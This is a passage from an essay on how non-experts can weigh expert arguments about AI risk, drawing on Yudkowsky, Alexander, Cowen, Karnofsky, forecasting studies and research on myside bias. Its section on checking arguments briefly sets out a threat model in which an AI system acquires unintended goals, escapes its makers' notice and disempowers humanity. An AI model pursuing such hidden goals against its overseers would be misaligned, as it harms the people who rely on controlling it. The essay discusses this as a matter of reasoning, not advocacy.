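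The principle is a piece of probability theory that readers can check by hand. It suits a self-taught writer whose opponents are professors, but his reasons for liking it don't affect whether it is correct.

### When the reader sees only part of the case

Yudkowsky himself says that nobody can do without authority completely. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and a reader cannot tell from the argument alone what the speaker has overlooked. Judging the strength of a step in the argument may also take intuitions that an expert built up over thirty years. Yudkowsky would therefore give slightly more credence to a statement about probability if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if it came from himself. He adds that a strong argument easily outweighs this small advantage, as when he found an error in one of Jaynes's books by doing the algebra.

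An expert's opinion also tells the reader something beyond her argument if she has evidence that the argument leaves out. A researcher at an AI company, for example, may have seen test results that her employer has not published. The reader can't inspect those results, so her opinion is still some evidence about the risk after he has checked every line she wrote. He should give it as much weight if she is calm as if she is alarmed.

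Many arguments also have missing steps. During the 2012 dispute over the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, a forum commenter argued that only a proof without gaps can overrule authority. To accept an argument with a missing step, a reader has to believe that the speaker could supply it, which means judging the speaker. The commenter thought that only very impressive accomplishments would justify this belief, and that without them the simplest explanation for a gap is that the speaker can't fill it.

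Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, partly conceded the point after reading a draft of Karnofsky's (2012) critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He replied that its complaints were either correct or "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". Around the same time, a reader tried to write about Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson over how suddenly AI would overtake people. He reported that even after filling the gaps in Yudkowsky's case with his best guesses, he was left with very little. Another reader's outline of the same debate ran to 28 pages.

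The commenter was too quick to assume that an author who leaves out a step has nothing to put there, because authors also leave out steps to save space or because they think them obvious. A reader can often find out by asking for the missing steps. In 2023, for example, the economist Tyler Cowen challenged Yudkowsky and his allies on a podcast to produce a mathematical model of the danger, according to *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an actual mathematical model for AI X-Risk*. To build one, they would have to state every step, and an outsider could then see which numbers the result depends on, though not whether those numbers were right.

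An argument can also be complete and honest and still mislead, if the speaker picked it from many candidates. Suppose supporters of the earlier claim, which starts at 50%, try ten independent lines of argument and publish one that works. If the claim is true, they will almost certainly find one. If it is false, each line has a 20% chance of working, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A reader who knows how they found the argument should therefore move only to about 53%, not to 80%. Strict proofs are exempt, because no amount of searching will turn up a sound proof of something false, but neither side of the AI dispute has one.

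*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy 2024) describes how the tobacco industry used this kind of selection, paying for research that drew attention to real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. A reader could have confirmed each finding and still ended up with a false picture. An advocate who collects only the alarming experiments on AI systems can mislead readers in the same way, and so can a sceptic who collects only the failed predictions of doom. Checking the collected evidence more carefully won't show what was left out, so the reader has to look at what the other side would have included.

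### Refusing to be argued into things

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), Alexander defends a much more drastic response to persuasive arguments. He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory, when he was young. Velikovsky's case seemed so obviously correct that Alexander could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed devastating, but the replies to them seemed just as good, and this continued for several more rounds.

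Reading other cranks got him out of this. Each had a theory of what lay behind the story of Noah's flood, and each theory seemed practically proven to him. But the theories contradicted each other, so at least some of the arguments had to be wrong. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and that he should accept what archaeology professors say. If somebody now shows him a brilliant case for rewriting Bronze Age history, he will agree that it makes complete sense but will not change his mind.

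He calls this policy epistemic learned helplessness and defends it as correct probability theory. If a false argument would sound just as convincing to him as a true one, then the fact that an argument sounds convincing is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep his original view. This is the case in the first row of the table above, where a reader gains nothing from the argument and 15 points from the expert.

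Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and applies the policy mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He concedes that, although people who never learned this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. The policy also preserves whatever a person already believes. Someone who grew up among believers in astrology would find the argument that astrology doesn't work strange, and so would resist it.

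Cowen recommends something close to this policy for AI risk in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He writes that "arguing back" on the advocates' chosen terms is the wrong response. He prefers "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely because nobody can foresee the effects of a technology this large. He finds it distressing to read about people who argued themselves into worrying about AI, and he is especially wary of "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories".

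Alexander had defended refusing to listen to clever arguments about the Bronze Age, but in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) he objects to Cowen's reasoning, accusing him of concluding that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He replies that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that would be no reason to think it harmless. He adds that Cowen can't simply rely on how often such things have gone wrong in the past, because the answer depends on what one counts. Perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture have left humanity alive, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution and wiped it out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

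Alexander's two positions are compatible. A person who ignores an argument goes back to what he would otherwise have believed. In ancient history, that is a settled view professors have built up over generations. On AI risk, that default view is itself in dispute, so a reader who refuses to hear the arguments has no neutral view to return to. It is also unclear what counts as refusing to act. Cowen thinks people should "take the plunge" and develop the technology, while an advocate would say the cautious course is to wait.

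Alexander's reply does not rebut another of Cowen's points. Cowen thinks that people who reason about the far future from scratch will grow gloomier the longer they talk, because destruction is easier to describe than a world in which everything holds together. If he is right, arguments for disaster are easier to produce than arguments for safety, whichever conclusion is true, and readers should discount them for the same reason they discount an argument chosen from ten. But Cowen offers no measurement of this effect, and people also find it easy to tell stories in which a new technology makes everyone rich.

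### What a good debating performance shows

A reader who can't judge an argument may still try to judge how well people argue. Goldman distinguishes the two. In direct justification, a listener reasons about the subject itself, such as rocks, viruses or AI systems, and comes to believe the conclusion because he can see that the premises are true and support it. In indirect justification, he reasons about the people arguing. He infers from the way the expert argued that she knows more than her opponent, and then that she is probably right. Indirect justification therefore depends on two extra inferences, either of which can fail.

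Most arguments contain some steps that a layperson can judge, though laypeople probably can't judge a whole argument. Some philosophers think that outsiders can't assess experts' arguments directly. Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and Nonexpert Credibility*, calls direct assessment a "non-starter", because a layperson who could evaluate the experts' arguments would not have to choose an expert.

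For the indirect kind, Goldman relies mainly on which expert leaves the other's points unanswered, and much less on speed and polish. A quick answer shows that the speaker has heard the objection before, but a person can spend twenty years defending a mistake. An advocate who has argued about AI risk since the early 2000s will have a fast reply to almost anything, while a computer scientist who first meets the subject on a stage will hesitate. Her hesitation suggests that she may not have considered the advocate's case before, but it is hardly a reason to believe that case.

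Fluency is evidence of being right only if people who are right are fluent more often than people who are wrong. Where good performers earn money or fame, people who are wrong may be fluent more often. Suppose 50% of the speakers who are right about some question are fluent, compared with 90% of those who are wrong, because somebody has trained them. A listener who initially thought a speaker had a 50% chance of being right should lower that to about 36% on finding the speaker fluent. Levy thinks real disputes, such as the one over climate change, are like this. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

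Grundmann also rejects debating skill as a sign of expertise, because a quack may debate as well as a competent expert, or better. Counting only good objections and correct answers would not help, he argues, because a listener who could recognise those would already be an expert. He seems right about the quality of rebuttals, but his argument weakens Goldman's main sign less, because a listener can sometimes tell that a speaker gave no answer at all.

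Even silence from experts is hard to interpret, because they reasonably ignore many bad objections. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi has argued that laypeople can trust experts only if the experts publicly answer even poor objections, since laypeople cannot tell which ones are poor. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, replies that people who can't tell good objections from bad ones can't judge the answers either. He thinks they can instead reason that if an objection were any good, experts would have dealt with it by now. This works only if experts would take up a serious objection, change their minds if it succeeded, and do so publicly enough for ordinary people to hear about it. The reasoning therefore applies to big questions, such as whether humans are warming the climate, but not to a small revision to the estimated amount of warming, which no newspaper would report.

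Both sides of the AI dispute are tempted to use this reasoning. A sceptic may say that if the case for catastrophe were sound, the whole field would have accepted it by now. An advocate may say that if a good rebuttal existed, somebody would have produced it. Both assume that some group of people can reliably settle the question and has had time to do so. Levy admits that the reasoning feels the same to someone who trusts the wrong experts as to someone who trusts the right ones.

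### Does choosing an expert take expertise?

In a 2024 paper, Levy extends this doubt to all five of Goldman's sources of evidence. He accepts that they are the right things to look at, but argues that using them properly takes knowledge that novices lack. A driver can see that his new brake pads work, for example, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. To find out whether his mechanic recommends too many replacements, he would need a large sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random. A reader who wants to discount a researcher for her funding has to know whether that money distorts her field more than the grants and prestige everybody in it depends on.

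Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert judges questions outside her field, and they generally regard such judgements as unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who picks a winner between two experts is doing the same thing with even less preparation. In his view, people actually extend trust they already have. A person who trusts a university trusts the people it gives degrees to. Someone who trusts a bad source will use the same criteria just as conscientiously and end up trusting bad experts. Levy advises people to "trust well", but concedes that this advice may not be very useful.

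He weakens the argument by conceding in a footnote that deciding between two answers may take less expertise than working one out, because the judge can start from what the rivals agree on. In the later *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley also allow that outsiders with relevant skills are entitled to judge for themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they know how and to whom to defer.

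Grundmann suggests that novices start by taking membership of a properly working scientific community as a provisional sign of basic competence, and then look at what its members agree on. Levy could answer that this also means extending trust, in this case to science. For AI risk, the suggestion also leaves open which scientific community is responsible for the question.

A better reply is that Levy demands too much. He shows that novices can go wrong with every criterion, but the criteria would be useless only if novices who used them did no better than chance. In the example above, a reader who judged correctly 70% of the time still gained 12 points from his own verdict. Levy's examples give good reason to think that the figure falls to around 50% or lower where skilled people are working to deceive, but not that it is that low everywhere. He also says that if a criterion were useful in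 a long-running dispute, people would already have used it and settled the dispute. But a particular reader may never have looked into the dispute, and may learn a great deal in an afternoon from sources that both sides accept. Levy's argument is therefore a stronger reason to be modest about one's verdict in old, well-funded disputes than to avoid trying to reach one.

### Checking an AI-risk argument piece by piece

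An educated outsider does best to divide an argument into the parts he can judge and the parts he can't. The first job is to write it out as numbered claims, because a gap that is invisible in an essay is often obvious in a list. A typical argument for AI risk might look like this:

1. Companies will build systems far more capable than people.
2. Training will give at least one such system goals that its makers did not intend.
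3. The makers will not discover this in time.
4. A system with those goals and abilities will permanently disempower humanity.

The next step is to check the definitions, which takes patience but no technical training. In the second claim, "goal" may mean only a tendency that shows up in tests, while in the fourth it has to mean an aim that the system pursues over a long period and against resistance. If the evidence supports only the first meaning and the conclusion depends on the second, the author has left out a step. "Capable" can shift in the same way, from being able to pass examinations to being able to defeat governments. A sceptic's terms need checking too. When a sceptic says that AI is an invention like any other, the reader should ask whether earlier inventions could make plans, since the comparison may depend on ignoring that difference.

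The reader can then check whether the conclusion follows, and how strongly. Experiments in which training sometimes produces unintended goals do not show that training will do so in the systems that matter, or that those goals will be dangerous. If each of the four claims has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Someone who uses this argument alone to put the danger at 99% must give the four claims an average probability above 99.7%. Someone who puts it below 1% must give them an average below about 32% and also rule out every other route to catastrophe. Most people who state either figure have not said which claims they are so sure about.

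Some reassuring arguments fail the same kind of check. Alexander considers the idea that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance must be about 1%. Readers can see the mistake without knowing anything about AI. The outcomes need not be equally likely, and anyone can lengthen the list by inventing more.

An outsider can then check the cited facts, such as whether a quoted person said the words, whether an experiment involved a real product or an artificial set-up, and whether its result was as large as the author implies. He usually can't tell whether the experiment was well designed. But if an author misreports three sources out of five, the reader has reason to doubt the author's other premises too, without judging anyone's manner or motives.

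Readers will still be unable to check some claims. Goldman distinguishes statements that outsiders cannot assess because they don't understand the vocabulary, which a good explanation can fix, from statements they cannot assess even in plain words. Anyone can understand the claim that a system's makers will not discover its real goals in time, but an outsider cannot find out whether it is true. The same goes for claims about whether results from today's systems will hold for much more capable ones, and about how much damage a system could do with a given level of skill in biology.

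Readers can test how much weight to give their own verdict by deliberately repeating Alexander's experience with Velikovsky. They would read the best advocate they can find, then the best sceptic, then the advocate's reply. If each convinces them completely in turn, they belong near the top of the table and should give other people's judgement more weight than their own. They belong further down if they can say which numbered claim the sceptic weakened and why the reply failed to answer the objection.

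The reader has to rely on testimony for the remaining claims, and the right expert depends on the claim. A researcher who trains large models is worth hearing on whether training produces unintended goals, but she may know no more than the reader about whether a government would notice the danger in time, or whether a laboratory would sell a stranger the ingredients of a weapon.

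## What intelligence shows about accuracy

When listeners have to take some of an advocate's claims on trust, his admirers often point to his intelligence. In the 2010 dispute on LessWrong, Yudkowsky told a doubter to start with his essays on quantum mechanics. *Other Existential Risks* treated this reply as an appeal to intelligence and answered it with the story of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck.

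### A brilliant man on human survival

Grothendieck was one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century. René Thom, who had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, called his technical superiority "crushing". In 1970 Grothendieck left his research institute and founded an ecological group, Survivre et Vivre. He came to think mathematics was hardly worth studying while humanity's survival was in doubt, and he handed out the group's documents at a congress in Nice. His colleagues thought he was hopeless at politics. After an inconclusive first round in the 1965 presidential election, newspapers reported that de Gaulle had not been elected. Grothendieck asked whether France would no longer have a president, and a colleague had to explain what a runoff was.

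The post concluded that Grothendieck's mathematics and Yudkowsky's skill at interpreting quantum mechanics had no bearing on either man's ability to plan for human survival. It added that anyone who wants to rank people by intellect should not start with Yudkowsky. Mikhail Gromov, who won the Abel Prize in mathematics, also fears for humanity, but because he expects the Earth to run out of water, soil and metals in about fifty years. The post rated Gromov's work much more impressive than Yudkowsky's and, since neither Gromov nor Yudkowsky had substantiated his warning, took Gromov's more seriously by default.

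One commenter distinguished between high IQ, extensive knowledge and skill at weighing evidence, and thought Yudkowsky had meant the last of these. He agreed that Grothendieck's case shows that intelligence isn't everything, but he still expected it to help and thought "no bearing" was too strong. The post's author replied by asking how closely skill at weighing evidence about quantum mechanics correlates with skill at weighing evidence about threats to humanity.

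The commenter was right about what one example can prove. Grothendieck's example refutes the claim that brilliant people are always sound about human survival, but hardly anybody believes that claim. It can't show that brilliance is useless, because the author chose him for being both brilliant and unsound. To find out whether ability helps, someone would have to take many people of differing ability and count how often each is right. The story is also weak evidence that Grothendieck was wrong. Not knowing what a runoff is made him a poor campaigner, but he could still have been right that humanity was in danger.

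Intelligence and rationality are different, though psychologists dispute how different. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, describe rationality as the disposition and ability to think analytically in order to make decisions that best serve one's aims or follow the laws of probability. They treat it as an open question whether tests can separate this from intelligence. Disposition matters because a person may be able to look for evidence against his own view but seldom do it.

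### What the usual signs measure

Of the evidence people offer that an advocate is intelligent, test scores come closest to measuring intelligence. A typical test sets short puzzles with one right answer each, and a high score shows that someone finds patterns and handles abstractions well. But the puzzle's writer has already decided which facts are relevant, and deciding that is a large part of the work in the dispute over AI.

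Good writing shows verbal skill and usually wide reading. One commenter in the 2010 thread thought Yudkowsky's essays also showed "extraordinarily rare sanity". That may be so, but readers tend to find an author sane when they agree with him, so such praise will come mostly from people he has already persuaded.

Yudkowsky pointed to the interpretation of quantum mechanics as a hard problem that he believed he had got right. He defends the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. The doubter replied that many scientists disregard the debate because the interpretations make no additional predictions. People who can't judge the physics have to take Yudkowsky's answer on trust, so they can't use it to test his judgement.

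Testimony from able peers shows how someone comes across to people who are hard to impress. It is most valuable from an opponent, as when Pinker called Alexander's brilliance enviable while rejecting his conclusions. Success in a hard field is probably the best evidence of the five, because experiments fail when the ideas behind them are wrong, however well a person talks. But success also reflects knowledge, persistence and luck, and it shows what someone can do where results come back quickly. Hinton and LeCun have both succeeded in a hard field, and they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

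### How much ability helps forecasters

The best evidence that ability improves judgement about the future comes from a forecasting tournament that US intelligence services sponsored from 2011. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) followed 743 people through the tournament's first two years. Before forecasting, they took a short version of Raven's matrices, a test of choosing the piece that completes a visual pattern. They also answered arithmetic questions, problems with a tempting wrong answer, and a quiz on world politics. They then gave probabilities for up to 199 events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date.

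People with higher Raven scores tended to forecast more accurately, with a correlation of 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Combining the reasoning tests into a single measure of intelligence gave a correlation of 0.22. Squaring that figure gives the share of the variation in accuracy that intelligence accounted for, about 5%.

A bet makes these figures easier to picture. Take two forecasters at random and back the one with the higher test score to be the more accurate. If scores and accuracy both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, the bet wins with probability

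½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

For the Raven test, that is 57%. The table gives the same calculation for other things Mellers and colleagues measured.

| Back the forecaster who... | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| describes herself as more open-minded | 0.10 | 53% |
| knows more about politics | 0.22 | 57% |
| scores higher on the Raven test | 0.23 | 57% |
| spends longer on each question | 0.30 | 60% |
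| revises her forecasts more often | 0.49 | 66% |

Intelligence therefore helps identify accurate forecasters, but knowledge of the subject is an equally good guide, and the way forecasters work is a better one. The last row somewhat overstates the advantage of frequent revisers. Events become easier to predict as they approach, and people who keep revising make more of their forecasts when the answer is nearly known. When the researchers looked only at first forecasts, the advantage disappeared.

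The advantage of intelligence shrank as the tournament went on. The correlation between Raven scores and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first fifty questions to 0.10 on the last fifty. Mellers and colleagues had predicted this decline if practice makes up for differences in ability, and their forecasters practised with constant feedback. People who forecast an AI catastrophe get no feedback on that question, so intelligence may keep its early advantage there, or perhaps nobody develops much skill.

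*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) studied 326 people in a later tournament. Intelligence, thinking style, political knowledge, overconfidence, age, gender and education together explained about 14% of the differences in forecasters' accuracy. These measures helped predict accuracy at the start, when nobody had a record, but past accuracy became the better predictor as results accumulated.

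Some specialised skills may be better evidence of accuracy than general intelligence is. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. The figure is that high partly because the test includes real forecasting questions. But two of the skills it measures predicted accuracy even after its developers controlled for general intelligence: attention to base rates (how often events of a given kind happen) and skill in applying Bayes' rule to new evidence. Listeners seldom have such scores for a public figure, but they can check whether he starts from base rates and says how much each new piece of evidence changed his estimate.

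### Why ability does not cure one-sidedness

All these studies measured overall accuracy. The charge of bias concerns errors that lean one way, and on those errors the evidence is much less favourable to clever people. "Myside bias" is psychologists' term for judging evidence more kindly when it supports one's own opinion. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* describes it as "virtually independent of intelligence" among university students.

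In one experiment, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West told American students that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban the car. Another group read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, was equally dangerous and that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students in the more intelligent half of the sample favoured their own country's car as much as the others did. Stanovich and West also looked at 15 opinions on which students leaned towards their own side, and the more intelligent half did not lean less on any of them.

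In experiments where participants are told to assume the premises and judge only whether the conclusion follows, the more intelligent ones are less swayed by their existing beliefs. They seem able to set their opinions aside but not to notice when they need to. This suggests that a fair way to test an intelligent advocate or sceptic is to ask outright for the best case against their own view. If they can't give one, their intelligence is little reassurance that they have weighed the opposing case.

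West and two colleagues found in 2012 that the bias blind spot Pronin described was somewhat larger in participants who scored higher on tests of ability and reflective thinking. They noted that most biases are either less common among abler people or unrelated to ability, though a magazine reported the study as showing that clever people are more prone to bias. The abler participants did have a slightly more flattering picture of themselves, which their resistance to the biases generally did not justify. So a brilliant person's assurance that he has checked himself for bias deserves no extra weight because he is brilliant.

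### Are clever people more biased?

Some critics go further and say that intelligence makes bias worse, because clever people are better at finding reasons for what they want to believe. The best-known evidence is an experiment by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues on what they called motivated numeracy. Participants had to read a table like this one, which uses invented figures:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
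|---|---|---|
| Used the skin cream | 210 | 90 |
| Did not use it | 80 | 20 |

The cream appears to do harm, since 70% of those who used it improved, against 80% of those who did not. Many people conclude that it works because they see that 210 is the largest number. Other participants saw a similar table about whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream table, but on the gun table they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Conservatives and liberals with strong numerical skills therefore disagreed more about the gun table than those with weak skills.

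One explanation is that numerate people accept a tempting answer if they like it and do the arithmetic only if they don't. An able advocate might likewise check reassuring evidence about AI more carefully than alarming evidence, and an able sceptic might do the opposite. But a 2021 replication attempt by Persson and colleagues did not confirm that numerate people are more prone to motivated reasoning.

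The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have also questioned what experiments of this kind measure. People on opposite sides of politics differ in what they already believe as well as in what they want to be true, and it is reasonable to be more suspicious of a result that contradicts what one has good reason to believe. Suppose a source that is right 75% of the time reports that handgun bans increase crime. A woman who has read a great deal and is 90% sure that bans reduce crime should, by Bayes' rule, think the report only 25% likely to be true. A man who has read little and is only 60% sure that they reduce it should think the report 67% likely to be true. She rejects the report and he accepts it, though neither is influenced by what they want to be true. If people of higher ability read more and hold firmer views, they will look more biased in such an experiment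 even when they are not.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a Vienna study, *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026), in which 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom took a 16-question news quiz and a 12-puzzle Raven test. The quiz covered immigration, climate change, inequality and controversial science, and its correct answers favoured each side equally often. For example, one question asked whether the census showed that Muslims make up more than 20% of the British population. The correct answer was no, which was less welcome to people opposed to immigration.

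Participants were right 18 percentage points more often when the correct answer suited their views. Each extra puzzle solved on the Raven test was associated with a quiz score about one percentage point higher, whether the correct answer was welcome or unwelcome. Someone who solved ten puzzles would therefore do about nine points better on both kinds of question than someone who solved two, but the gap between the two kinds, which is the lean described earlier, would stay at about 18 points.

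The results differed by topic. More education went with a wider gap on science but a narrower one on immigration, and higher Raven scores went with a narrower gap on inequality. In a second round, the researchers gave participants a hint for each question, correct 75% of the time, and let them change their answers. On science, people with higher Raven scores were more inclined to accept welcome hints and resist unwelcome ones. Cefala and colleagues suggest that opinions about science may be more closely tied to the identity of able people. That is plausible, but each person answered only four science questions, and one version of the hint analysis narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also say they cannot tell how much of the gap comes from wishes and how much from prior beliefs, so the objection about prior beliefs applies to their study too.

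Clever people therefore seem about as one-sided as everyone else on average, and possibly more one-sided on subjects central to their identity. AI risk might well be such a subject for people who have spent their careers warning about it or building the technology. But nobody in these studies answered questions about AI, so a critic who says advocates are more biased because they are clever is guessing.

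The gap in the Vienna study was 18 points, far larger than the roughly 2 points in an American study with much easier questions. The countries and methods also differed, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. If difficulty explains much of it, people rely most on their preferences when the facts are hardest to judge. That would be a concern for claims about whether AI will kill everyone, which is among the hardest questions to judge.

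### Comparing people who are all able

Even where intelligence improves accuracy, comparing the intelligence of the leading figures in this dispute is a poor way to choose between them. Differences in a quality predict less within a group whose members vary little in it than they do in the general population, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. In a random crowd, for example, the taller of two people would have a clear advantage at basketball. Among professionals, nearly all of whom are very tall, height is a much weaker guide to which of two players is better.

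If *r* is the correlation in the whole population, and *u* is the group's spread in ability divided by the population's, the correlation inside the group is

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

The formula assumes that ability affects accuracy in the same way at every level and that everything else affecting accuracy varies as much inside the group as outside it. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and accuracy is 0.40 among adults in general, which is higher than Mellers and colleagues found in their sample. The spread of intelligence among the most intelligent 2% of people is about a third of the spread in the population, so *u* is about 0.33 and the correlation within that group falls to about 0.14. The more intelligent of two random adults would be the more accurate one 63% of the time, compared with about 54% of the time for two people from the top 2%.

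The tournament entrants also covered a restricted range of intelligence. They needed a university degree, and on one reasoning test they averaged about the same as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The correlation of 0.22 therefore probably understates how much intelligence matters among people in general. Neuroscience News' *Smarter Minds Predict Better* reports a study of a much more varied group, English people over fifty, in which those with higher IQs predicted their own life expectancy more accurately. The student experiments on myside bias have the same weakness, since a relation with intelligence could be harder to see among students than in the public. The Vienna study partly answers that objection, because its samples resembled the general population and the gap still did not shrink as Raven scores rose.

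Yudkowsky, Alexander, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Pinker are all clearly able. Working out which of them is the most intelligent would take a lot of effort and would make a listener only slightly better than chance at picking who is right. A difference in knowledge could easily outweigh that small advantage, since knowledge of politics predicted accuracy as well as intelligence did, even in a tournament open to amateurs.

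### What a show of intelligence answers

Showing that advocates are intelligent does answer the crude charge that they believe in the danger because they are too stupid to see through it. Anyone who assumed this about Yudkowsky should change their mind after reading a few of his better essays, and should then give his arguments a proper hearing. Someone who already thought he was clever learns very little from more evidence of it.

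The same essays can't show that he understands how companies train large models, because an intelligent person can be ignorant of a subject he has never worked in. They also don't refute the charge that he is biased. Sceptics gain just as little by citing the brilliance of a scientist who isn't worried about AI.

Baron (2018) argues in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* that people should judge authorities by whether they think in an actively open-minded way, which includes looking for reasons they might be wrong. This standard is closer to what the charge of bias is about, but listeners should apply it to what people do, not how they describe themselves. In the tournament, self-described open-mindedness had a correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy. Better evidence would be an advocate naming an objection that made him lower his estimate, or a sceptic naming one that made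 him raise it, and saying by how much.

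## What degrees, publications and endorsements show

An intelligent advocate may still know little about AI, so listeners also look at his credentials. A credential shows that members of a field judged someone competent at that field's tasks. For example, examiners license a pilot after watching her land aeroplanes, so her licence is good evidence that she can land another one, but it doesn't show whether her airline will go bankrupt.

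How much a credential adds to a new claim depends partly on whether the field's members find out when they are wrong. Some experts design signs to warn people about buried nuclear waste ten thousand years from now. They can award each other degrees and prizes, but none of them will live to learn whether the signs work. Their credentials show that they have mastered what their colleagues consider relevant, but are much weaker evidence that their signs would keep anyone away.

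How much a credential supports a claim also depends on whether the claim falls within the holder's field. Suppose that competent members of a field answer its yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and everyone else 60% of the time. If a credential makes it 95% likely that its holder is competent, she can be expected to answer those questions correctly 88.5% of the time. On a question where her training is no help, she will be right 60% of the time, and a second doctorate in the same subject would not change that. She will also be right only 60% of the time within her field if it lacks feedback and its examiners are right only 60% of the time.

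Nobody has had feedback on the claim that AI will kill everyone, and the claim draws on several fields at once.

### The case against the self-taught advocate

Yudkowsky has no degree and has published little peer-reviewed work, and few prominent computer scientists endorsed his conclusions during the Singularity Institute's first decade. A critic can build a serious argument from these facts. University training makes students show their work to experts who can see their mistakes, and makes them learn what others have already tried. A self-taught writer chooses his own reading and problems and, to a large extent, his own critics. If Yudkowsky had spent ten years explaining a sound argument about the most important question in the world, some of the people best able to judge it should have said it was sound.

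Karnofsky made much of this case in 2012, when he explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He was not dismissing the subject. Two years earlier, on the blog of GiveWell (2010), he had written that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He doubted the institute, and he listed what he had looked for and not found:

- **Endorsements.** Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He could find no statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views, and from their talks he thought they disagreed.
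- **Tests of ability.** The institute hoped to build a safe superhuman AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. Karnofsky wanted to see its staff first achieve something that outsiders could recognise, such as a commercially useful invention.
- **Evidence of superior rationality.** Staff and supporters seemed to believe that they reasoned better than other people. Karnofsky had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but he compared them to good essays about basketball, which don't show that their author can play.
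- **Publications.** Output per person seemed low, and Yudkowsky was planning popular books.

He also mentioned a theft in 2009 that had cost the institute $118,803, in a year when its budget was $541,080.

Karnofsky also objected to the argument itself, mainly because software usually works as a tool. Google Maps, for example, calculates routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. He thought a very advanced AI could work the same way and would then be much safer than an "agent" that carried out its own plans. He found no clear answer to this in the institute's publications.

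Muehlhauser, the institute's director, conceded that it lacked impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them. He noted that the leading AI textbook now had several pages on the risk and discussed Yudkowsky's work. He argued that an organisation looking thirty years ahead can't get quick feedback, and admitted that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. The institute did have some praise from inside the industry. In a conversation with Karnofsky published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, quoted a Google developer, Moshe Looks, who had told AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

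Most of Karnofsky's list was a fair test of an organisation asking for money. A theft and few publications are good reasons to fund someone else, but they are hardly evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous. The missing endorsements were the exception, because Karnofsky took them as evidence about the argument itself.

### What the experts' silence meant

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that any important topic has a community of experts who can be identified by their credentials. He thought that if those experts did not endorse the Singularity Institute's views, they probably had strong counterarguments that they saw no need to state. He guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of these counterarguments.

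By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind, and he wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives a longer account. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risk, or afraid of looking unserious, but had no particular reasons for dismissing it. Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky thought its message was much the same as the institute's and expected AI researchers to ignore or mock it. Instead, Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. Friends reported that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, and Karnofsky saw no researcher use his argument about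 tools.

Experts' silence counts much less against a case if they probably never examined it. Suppose that when experts examine a case, the chance that at least one of them publicly endorses it is 70% if the case is sound and 10% if it is unsound. If they have examined it and all stay silent, a listener who thought the case 50% likely to be sound should lower that estimate to 25%. But if there is only a 10% chance that they examined it, silence is very likely either way (93% if the case is sound, 99% if it is unsound), and the listener should lower the estimate only to about 48%.

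Karnofsky had learned that the second situation was closer to the truth. That removed a reason for doubt but added little reason for belief. He also judged as a layman that the published criticisms of *Superintelligence* were weak, and he added that people who still held his old view might be perfectly reasonable.

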